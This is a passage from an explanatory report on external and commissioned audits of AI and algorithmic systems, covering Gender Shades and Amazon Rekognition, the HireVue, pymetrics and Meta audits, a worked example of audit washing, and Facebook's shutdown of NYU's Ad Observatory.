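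Random assignment also needs enough auditors to draw from. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join than the trial had room for. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluators of the most advanced AI models employed only a few hundred people, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. These groups specialise (Apollo Research, for example, in deception), so a random draw could easily pick one with the wrong expertise. It would make more sense to assign auditors randomly within a speciality, for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

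Changing who pays might also achieve less in AI because evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to test the next model needs to stay on good terms with them, even if it takes no fee. In Gujarat, the rules already specified which pollutants auditors measured and required every completed report to go to the regulator, and the trial changed only the terms on which auditors were hired. An AI company that cannot choose its auditor may still be able to narrow the audit's questions, withhold records or keep the report private.

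No comparable experiment on people who audit AI appears to exist. Brundage and colleagues considered several options, including payment by insurers, a levy on the industry and a pool run by a regulator, but recommended none because there was so little evidence. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of private AI regulators who lose money if they miss unsafe behaviour, and warns that this risk could deter firms from entering the market. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) trains an AI model as an auditor and adjusts its rewards, but such a model has no client to lose, so the results are weak evidence of how a consultancy would behave.

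As a modest step, *Audit Cards* (2025) asks evaluators to report how they were paid, what their contracts restricted and whether any incentive might have biased the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes much further and comes close to the Gujarat design. In its example of an educational AI tool, a committee assigns the evaluator and an independent fund pays it for reaching set milestones. Unlike the Gujarat bonus, which rewarded accurate readings, these milestones reward finishing the work. The proposal would also have accredited bodies certify evaluators. Certification alone would be a weak substitute for repeat tests, since it did not keep auditors honest under Gujarat's old system.

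## Gender Shades, an audit published without the companies' consent

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The companies had not requested the audit, so they could not choose a lenient auditor, and the researchers did not need anyone's permission to publish the results. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Microsoft was one of the companies tested, so even this audit was not entirely external.

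The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that makes Face++. Microsoft and IBM had large market shares. Buolamwini and Gebru added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work best on people from the region where the systems were developed.

### The test

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of the two existing image sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and helps doctors judge the risk of skin cancer. The three lightest types counted as lighter and the other three as darker.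 Buolamwini and Gebru labelled everyone male or female, based on their names, titles and appearance, because the products used only those two labels.

Gender Shades tested the software in April and May 2017. The table shows the share of each group whose gender the software got wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
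| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set and at least 61% of each product's mistakes. A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known this. The results were worse still for women with some of the darker skin types. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that their error rate reached 47%, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

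Poor photographs could have explained some of this, since the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were good and had the most varied skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's software misclassified only darker-skinned women. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin, though, so the comparison is fairly rough.

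### What the auditors could not see

All three companies sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send in a photograph and get back an answer. The auditors used it as any software developer would. They could measure how often each product failed and for whom, but they could not find out why. They suspected that the training data contained too few people who looked like the women the software got wrong, but could not confirm it because none of the companies described its training data. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", without the underlying probability, so the auditors could not check whether a different cut-off would have treated the groups more equally. They also could not learn from the API who was buying the software or what happened to the people it misjudged.

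Buolamwini and Gebru made three of the five decisions that an audited company often controls. They chose what to examine, who would do the work and what to publish. The companies still decided what outsiders could learn about how their products worked internally and whether to change anything.

### Notice first, names later

On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. About seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018, *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. The companies had a chance to respond but could not block publication. Security researchers who find a software flaw follow a similar routine, warning the maker privately and allowing time for a repair before they publish.

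IBM used the time to test a new version, and Buolamwini presented the company's updated results alongside her own. IBM reported that, on its own replica of the test, the new version was wrong about 3.46% of darker-skinned women. A retest that August found an error rate of 16.97%, nearly five times as high. The results differed because IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

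### The retest

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the same portraits through the three products in August 2018. They added two companies the first audit had not named: Amazon, whose Rekognition software police were using, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm that had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
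|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three named companies had all released new versions of their systems, and each had improved most for the groups on which it had performed worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed about as well as the named companies had a year earlier. This is what one would expect if being named had prompted the improvements.

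This comparison is still far less rigorous than the Gujarat trial, which assigned the new auditors to plants at random. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The researchers picked both companies for particular reasons, and Kairos had already engaged with the findings even though they didn't name it. IBM may also have begun its repair before it heard from the auditors. Around the time of publication, a representative told MIT News that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although the company had then checked the model against Buolamwini's test.

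Even if the audit caused the improvement, the companies faced more than public naming. They also received private notice and heavy press coverage, and they knew that two rivals were in the same table. Raji and Buolamwini think the rivalry mattered, because a company that ignored the problem would look worse once a competitor had fixed it. That is plausible but untested. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably affected what they worked on. But nobody can tell from five companies how much of that effect was due to public naming.

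The improvement was also narrow. The auditors had not released the portraits they used, but the paper contained everything a company needed to rebuild the set, so companies may have tuned the new versions to this one test. The retest left out any face that the software failed to detect. That problem had prompted Buolamwini's research, when a program could not find her face until she put on a white mask.

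IBM built a database of a million faces to help researchers study diversity, an effort that a representative credited partly to the company's relationship with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people who uploaded them had not agreed to this use.

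### Amazon disputes the test

Amazon responded differently. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud business AWS, called the follow-up study misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He made several objections, some better than others.

Wood's first objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Facial analysis estimates general features such as gender or whether someone is smiling, while facial recognition tries to match one face with another, and Wood said that the two use different technology and training data. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. Her reply justifies testing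 the gender feature, but Wood was right that its error rate does not measure how often Rekognition matches the wrong person.

He also complained that the study did not state its confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores an answer. IBM's two figures show how much a threshold can matter. Amazon recommended 99% for police work, but the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set or use a threshold. A high threshold can also hide a disparity. In the original audit, IBM's software reported near certainty for lighter-skinned people and noticeably lower confidence for darker-skinned women, so discarding its low-confidence answers would have removed many of the women it misclassified.

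Wood said the researchers had used an old version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. The test dated from August, so it did predate the version on sale when Wood responded, but Buolamwini asked how many customers had actually switched. Amazon could have settled the point by publishing figures for both versions.

Instead, AWS described its own tests. It found no significant difference in how accurately the new version guessed gender on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups. It also found no false matches at the 99% threshold when it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces. Buolamwini objected that nobody could assess these results without knowing more about the images. Ethnic groups are also a poor substitute for skin type, because skin type varies so much within a group.

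Finally, Wood said that AWS could not reproduce the study and that the researchers had not taken up its offers to work together. A group of 26 researchers defended the study in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. They pointed out that the test images were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft had got comparable results without a licence by following the paper's instructions, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Johnson's *Black women, AI, and overcoming historical patterns of abuse* reports that the number of supporters later passed 70.

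Their support made it harder to dismiss two young researchers, one of them still a student, but outsiders still could not establish what was happening inside Rekognition. Amazon had the evidence and chose how much to release. In November 2018, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, asked for any internal tests of the product's accuracy by race, gender, skin colour and age. He was still asking a year and a half later, in *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (Gomez, 2020).

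### The federal test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology soon tested face recognition itself, on a far larger scale. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 18 million government photographs through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They agreed with Amazon that the gender studies had not tested face recognition, and they regretted that people so often cited those studies as if they had.

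But they found large demographic differences in recognition too. The rate of false positives, in which software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In surveillance or visa and immigration work, a false positive can lead to a false accusation or detention. With American police photographs, false positives were most common for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had higher false positive rates than men. The rate of the opposite error, failing to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by less than a factor of three.

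The differences varied by algorithm. Some very accurate algorithms for searching large databases had no detectable gap in false positives, and several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, where many others did badly. A police force therefore needed results for the product it used. It could not get them for Rekognition because Amazon, unlike many competitors, had not let the government assess it. AWS had said that it wanted to work with the institute but that Rekognition was too large and interconnected to download and test elsewhere. So the federal results supported the general worry about biased face recognition but did not show whether Rekognition was biased.

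### Amazon's pause on police use

On 10 June 2020 Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year. It is unclear whether the audit led to this decision. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* describes the research as instrumental in revealing the bias, but Amazon did not mention the research in its short statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules.

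Amazon's announcement also came as protests spread across the country after a white police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis on 25 May. Two days earlier, IBM had told Congress that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. Democrats in Congress were proposing limits on federal police use of the technology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2020) pointed out that day that it had led a coalition against Amazon's police sales for two years. Some shareholders and employees had objected as well. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that Amazon gave no reason for the timing.

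The audits probably helped by giving these campaigns something to cite. Amazon's shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. But when Amazon stopped, the studies had been public for well over a year and the protests had lasted about two weeks.

Amazon also set the terms of its own pause. Gomez complained that the announcement left unclear whether the pause covered existing contracts or federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In May 2021 the company extended the pause until further notice. It later told Computer Weekly that the pause applied to police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, which is narrower than a ban on selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that a former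 employee has since alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police anyway, and that Amazon denies this.

The wider effect on policing was smaller than the companies' fame might suggest. When Amazon extended the pause, The Independent noted that most American police departments were buying face recognition from lesser-known firms. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes AWS staff promoting other companies' products to police, including Veritone's software for tracking faces in video.

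IBM shut down the API that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Microsoft said in 2020 that it would not let police use its facial recognition until Congress passed a national law. Amazon still sells Rekognition, though it has closed some features to new customers. In September 2026, legislators brought back a bill that would require federal agencies to get Congress's explicit approval before using biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

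## Commissioned audits at HireVue, pymetrics and Meta

Amazon could dispute the audits of its facial analysis software partly because the researchers had tested it from outside, while Amazon kept the internal evidence. A company that commissions an audit can show the auditor such evidence, but it can also negotiate the terms. Two American vendors of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, commissioned audits in 2020, and Facebook (now Meta) commissioned several from 2018 onwards. These audits differed considerably in their terms and in how much outsiders could learn from the results.

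### HireVue

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, ORCAA, audited one use of it, ready-made assessments for people starting their careers, including students recruited on campus. The software scores each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and employers rank candidates by the scores. In the case ORCAA examined, the top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

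ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) presents the HireVue audit as an extended conversation. The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neurodivergent candidates, and asked each how the software could fail them. The auditors and HireVue agreed on which concerns mattered most. The auditors also read the company's documents on building and testing models and drew up lists of tasks for it. They did not examine the code or the training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people.

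The audit also left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales or performance reviews. ORCAA concluded that the ready-made assessments accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or standard psychological tests would have given. But it did not examine whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job, which matters because an algorithm can match human reviewers perfectly and still pick the wrong people.

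ORCAA found that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, and it listed several things to improve. The clearest change was to the scoring of very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little to analyse. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnic group, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue then had the algorithm score these answers too, which removed the difference. It is less clear whether minority candidates benefited, since an algorithm replaced the human scorer. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which repairs it had made.

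HireVue announced the results on 12 January 2021. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring only to the assessments it had examined. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so the sentence appeared to cover everything the company sold. The release mentioned the early-career assessment but called it a "representative" case, whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

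Few readers were in a position to notice the discrepancy between HireVue's press release and ORCAA's audit. They had to accept a legal agreement before opening the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Engler (2021) wrote in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* that he would have quoted the report to show that HireVue had misrepresented it, but he had been made to promise not to share it in any way. HireVue's terms therefore kept him from printing ORCAA's own caveat, which was the best evidence against the press release.

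Zuloaga replied that HireVue had been open, since it made the report available and its press release specified the scenario. This is only a partial answer, because the release disclosed that the audit covered one scenario but not that this scenario might be atypical. HireVue and its critics also disagree about who narrowed the audit. Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked for a single use case, while Engler thought the report made clear that ORCAA had proposed something broader. The report doesn't settle the disagreement, since it records only that ORCAA urged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case. O'Neil declined to discuss the audit with either The Markup or Engler.

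Other auditors were unhappy too. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, acknowledged that damage control might have been part of HireVue's motive, but he thought the company was sincere and wanted others to follow its example. ORCAA also gave HireVue, its client, credit for volunteering, and HireVue announced that the two would keep working together. Studies of other industries found that the prospect of more work gives auditors a reason to be lenient, but there is no evidence that it affected ORCAA's report.

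### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

The same press release announced that HireVue had stopped analysing candidates' faces in new assessments, but the audit did not bring this about. HireVue made the change early in 2020, before ORCAA started work in April, and ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before the audit.

A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, came at a more plausible time. On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2019), a campaign group, accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices. It alleged that the company used an opaque algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance and falsely denied using facial recognition. The agency confirmed to Bloomberg Law that it had received the complaint but would not comment further. When HireVue announced the change, EPIC (2021) linked it to the complaint.

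HireVue gave different reasons at different times for dropping facial data. In its press release, the company said that advances in language analysis had left the data with little to add. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the decision followed bad press as well as an internal review. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data usually supplied about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact, so the company gave up little by dropping it.

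Public criticism probably contributed, as Parker said it did, but nobody can separate the complaint's effect from that of other influences. The press had attacked the technology, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an adviser on fairness, had quit HireVue's advisory board in 2019 because the company resisted dropping it. The change was also gradual. Existing assessments kept using facial analysis until their annual review, so some applicants were still taking them in 2021.

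### Pymetrics

Pymetrics built a separate model for each employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best staff played 12 short games, and the software learned how their play differed from other people's. It then recommended applicants who played in a similar way. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a group of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their gender and race, to check whether it met the four-fifths rule. Company policy barred the use of any model that failed.

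A team at Northeastern University in Boston checked this process in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call their work a "cooperative audit", in which outside experts examine a willing company with its help. They asked five questions:

1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Did the models use race or gender as an input?
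3. Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data?
4. Did pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Could the way it prepared the data distort the test?

Pymetrics supplied the working files for seven completed models, five of them picked at random from recent jobs, and the full data for one. The auditors did not tell the company what tests they planned. The code applied the rule correctly and did not feed race or gender into the models. When the auditors supplied manipulated data, the software either corrected the bias or flagged it.

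The software did not prevent a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues considered this arrangement reasonable.

On the last question, they found that some groups skipped more games than others, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with the typical value for all players. Filling them this way could have hidden a real difference between groups. They tried several other methods, got much the same results, and concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit.

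Those limits were considerable. Before starting, the team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the categories that pymetrics used. They also would not look at combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, though Gender Shades had found the worst errors in a combination of this kind. Wilson and colleagues explain that US regulators do not treat these combinations as protected groups, and that a company choosing a less accurate model for their sake might face a legal challenge. The audit also did not cover whether the games predict success at work, or how the models performed on real applicants once employers were using them.

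### The pymetrics contract

Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics is public, which is rare for a commissioned audit. Pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. Wilson and colleagues had worried that payment would damage their credibility, but they also thought that working unpaid would set a precedent few auditors could afford to follow and would exploit the graduate students on the team. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings, so that pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result.

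Pymetrics could read any publication 30 days in advance and ask the university to remove confidential information. If the findings were bad, it could start fixing the problems during that time and have the fixes mentioned in the report. The university had "full and final editorial control" over the text. The contract also barred pymetrics from editing the final report before passing it on, so anyone who received the report would have received all of it, though pymetrics could still have issued a misleading press release.

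Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page has the contract, the budget and the final report, with one technical section removed. According to the page, Christo Wilson, who led the audit, also had to promise not to take a job with a competitor of pymetrics. The four auditors wrote the report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without the company. The later academic paper has eight authors, four of whom worked at pymetrics. Those four contributed to the background, design and discussion, but according to the paper they did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

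Raji and colleagues argue that letting pymetrics help frame the questions compromised the auditors' independence. They have a point about scope, because the company and the auditors negotiated in advance what the audit would leave out. Some exclusions had ordinary reasons, such as that computer scientists are not the right people to judge a psychological test. But an applicant might care more about whether the games measure anything useful than about whether the code follows a rule correctly.

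The criticism is much weaker on the other decisions, because the auditors chose their own tests, kept them secret and controlled the text. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler judged the pymetrics audit substantially deeper and more open than the HireVue one. He also noted that the academics who did the more thorough audit had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on clients. That fits the evidence from Gujarat on auditors' pay, but the two audits differed in too many ways to conclude that money was the reason.

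### What the applicants' data later showed

In a much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues have since tested what the audit left out. They obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all the jobs combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires.

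They then looked at each position separately, as US guidelines on hiring discrimination do. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, about 11% fell short of the rule by a statistically significant margin. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have got through.

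This does not mean the Northeastern team made a mistake. They checked whether pymetrics tested its models properly on a group of past players, and the people who apply for a particular job can differ from that group. They had warned about this and said they could not directly audit how well the group represented applicants. Pymetrics told them it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover this retesting.

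The newer figures have limits too. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and not all employers used the cut-off that Bommasani and colleagues applied. Failing the four-fifths rule is a reason to investigate an employer but does not prove illegal discrimination. Even so, an employer could have been wrong to take "passed the audit" to mean that the software would treat that employer's applicants evenly.

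### Meta

Facebook's civil rights audit shows that auditors can harshly criticize the company that hired them. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a review led by Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the auditors published their 89-page final report in July 2020. They called Facebook's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal" and described its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as a significant setback. They covered hate speech, election misinformation and advertising, so they reviewed the company's policies more than its algorithms.

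Facebook allowed the auditors' criticism to be published but kept control of the response. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, said that unless Facebook acted on the recommendations, they would be "a road map without a vehicle". Murphy later defended the audit's "tangible outcomes", which she thought Facebook's later crises had overshadowed, and the company did hire a senior civil rights official. The German Marshall Fund was more critical, pointing out that the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 had revived criticism of the same failings.

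The audit covered only the United States. Facebook also commissioned assessments of its effect on human rights in other countries. It published the one on Myanmar, where people had used the platform to spread hatred before and during mass violence against the Rohingya minority, but released only a summary of the one on India. Meta declined human rights groups' requests for the full India report. The German Marshall Fund reports that these groups accused company executives of delaying and narrowing the work.

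The Myanmar assessment was published but still drew criticism. The German Marshall Fund quotes a verdict, given without supporting detail, that it was closer to "ethics washing" than to anything substantive. The Fund also lists it as a case of a company auditing itself. That label is misleading, since Business for Social Responsibility did the work, but it shows how little credit a hired assessor may get. Because the report is public, readers can judge what the assessors examined and how directly they criticised the company.

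Meta controls the summary of its India assessment, so readers cannot use it to check whether executives narrowed the assessment or whether the worst findings made it into the public version. A company can have sound reasons to withhold parts of a human rights report, for example because local staff and people who spoke to the assessors might face reprisals. Under the proportionality test, that risk would justify removing names and identifying details, but it would justify withholding the whole report only if no edited version could protect them.

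### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how much these terms matter to someone who sees only a favourable report. Suppose 100 companies each sell one hiring system, 40 of the systems have a serious flaw, and every company commissions an audit. The auditors flag 80% of the flawed systems and mistakenly flag 10% of the sound ones. So 32 flawed and 6 sound systems get unfavourable reports, while 8 flawed and 54 sound systems get favourable ones. A buyer who sees a favourable report faces a 13% chance that the system is flawed (8 of 62), compared with 40% before the audit.

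If the companies hire lenient auditors who flag only 30% of flawed systems, 28 flawed systems get clean reports. The chance that a system with a clean report is flawed then rises to 34%.

A company can get a similar result from competent auditors by commissioning two independent audits and showing only the more favorable one. A flawed system with a 20% chance of passing each audit has a 36% chance of passing at least one. The chance that a system with a clean report is flawed then rises to about 20%. The increase would be smaller if both auditors used the same methods, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

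Narrowing an audit's scope also lets flawed systems pass. If 20 of the 40 flawed systems have a problem that the audit doesn't cover, such as games that don't predict job performance, the auditors will treat those 20 like sound systems and pass 18 of them.

| How the companies arrange the audits | Clean reports | Flawed systems among them | Chance that a clean report hides a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
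| Competent auditors, full scope | 62 | 8 | 13% |
| Two audits each, better one shown | About 74 | About 14 | About 20% |
| Half of the flawed systems have a problem outside the scope | 76 | 22 | 29% |
| Lenient auditors | 82 | 28 | 34% |

Withholding bad reports has a different effect. If the auditors are competent and each company has one audit, a system with a clean report still has a 13% chance of being flawed, however many bad reports are withheld. But the public never learns about the 38 flagged systems, 32 of which are flawed. If buyers knew that every company had been audited, they could treat the lack of a published report as a bad sign. In practice they don't know this, so they can't distinguish a company that withheld a bad report from one that was never audited. If another 100 companies with the same share of flawed systems were never audited, 138 companies would have no published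 report, and 72 of them (52%) would be selling a flawed system.

Nobody knows the real error rates of ORCAA or the Northeastern team, so the example cannot be used to quantify either audit. It does show how audit washing works, with a company getting people to read a weak or narrow report as if it came from the first row of the table. The German Marshall Fund calls the result false assurance, where a company can "claim credit without doing the work". Its example is Google, which had to submit outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The assessors compared Google with its own goals, and one assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

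By this standard, HireVue's press release was audit washing, even though ORCAA openly acknowledged in its report how little the audit covered. The term fits pymetrics less well, because anyone could look up what its audit had left out. It hardly fits Facebook's civil rights report, which made the company look bad. The problem with that report was that nobody could make Facebook act on it.

### Access that outsiders lack

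The Northeastern team read pymetrics' code, confirmed that race was not an input, and discovered that one employee could technically release a model without testing it. Defenders of commissioned audits can fairly reply that no applicant or journalist could have done this. Critics who want only uninvited audits would have to give up findings like these.

For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), researchers paid $2,250 for nine months' use of Humantic AI, a product that infers job applicants' personalities. A week into the tests, the company noticed what they were doing and offered to collaborate. They declined to avoid a conflict of interest, which meant giving up a chance to see its data and models. They also could not rule out that Humantic AI had changed its system after discovering them, though they had no reason to think so. Rumman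 Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing the results before release.

But a contract does not guarantee better access. ORCAA had a contract with HireVue and still examined no code or data, whether by its own choice or HireVue's. The reply therefore supports commissioned audits only when the auditors use what the company can show them.

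Researchers can also get good access without giving the company control over the findings. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics' records, and pymetrics ran a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models for them, to show what would have happened if those people had applied more widely. The researchers had to keep proprietary information confidential, but pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research, though it could have refused to share the data.

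## Platforms that blocked researchers or set the terms of their access

Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics' applicants because the company gave them the data. When a company doesn't share data, researchers can sometimes collect it from the product's users. Social media users, for example, can install software that copies what a platform shows them. The platform has not agreed to this and may try to stop it by closing accounts or suing under its terms of service.

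### The Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. According to The Markup, the researchers combined Facebook's public data with information from the volunteers about how advertisers had targeted them.

According to Flux (2021), Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Laura Edelson, the doctoral student who led the research, and Damon McCoy, a professor, shortly before the November 2020 US election. They kept using the extension. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and the project's pages and apps. It also cut off the researchers' access to its APIs, as Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021) reports. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists, some of them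 working on vaccine misinformation, had been getting Facebook data through the project. The researchers said that these users had effectively lost access too.

Edelson said Facebook disabled the accounts hours after her team told the company they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious but does not establish a motive, because Facebook had been trying to stop the extension since the previous autumn.

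Facebook said it was protecting privacy. In a statement quoted in Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021), it accused the project of using "unauthorized means to access and collect data". Mike Clark, a director on Facebook's privacy team, wrote that the extension evaded the company's detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. Carroll (2021), in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, quotes Clark's claim that Facebook had spent months trying to give three of the researchers the data they wanted in a way that protected privacy.

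Edelson answered that the extension collected data only from people who had agreed to use it and that the team anonymised the data, according to First Draft's *Facebook deals another blow to transparency over disinformation*. "We really don't collect anything that isn't an ad, that isn't public," she said in NYU Tandon's *Facebook boots NYU disinformation researchers off its platform*.

Volunteers can agree to share what is on their own screens, but they cannot consent for other people whose names appear there, so it matters whose usernames the extension collected. A group that pays to show voters a message has little claim to anonymity, much less than a private person who comments under the ad. If Edelson's description was accurate, the extension collected the names of advertisers but not those of commenters.

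Facebook's response also did not match its stated concern. The Markup notes that the company left the extension working but closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use Facebook's public research tools. The data collection Facebook objected to could continue, while the researchers lost access to data Facebook had chosen to publish. As a privacy measure, closing the accounts fails the proportionality test, even if it is Facebook's usual penalty for breaking its terms.

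Facebook had also suggested that a Federal Trade Commission order required it to act. The order came from a 2012 settlement over misleading privacy claims, and the commission had strengthened it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook later told *Wired* that the researchers had broken the company's own privacy rules, which it had written in response to the order, rather than the order itself, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*.

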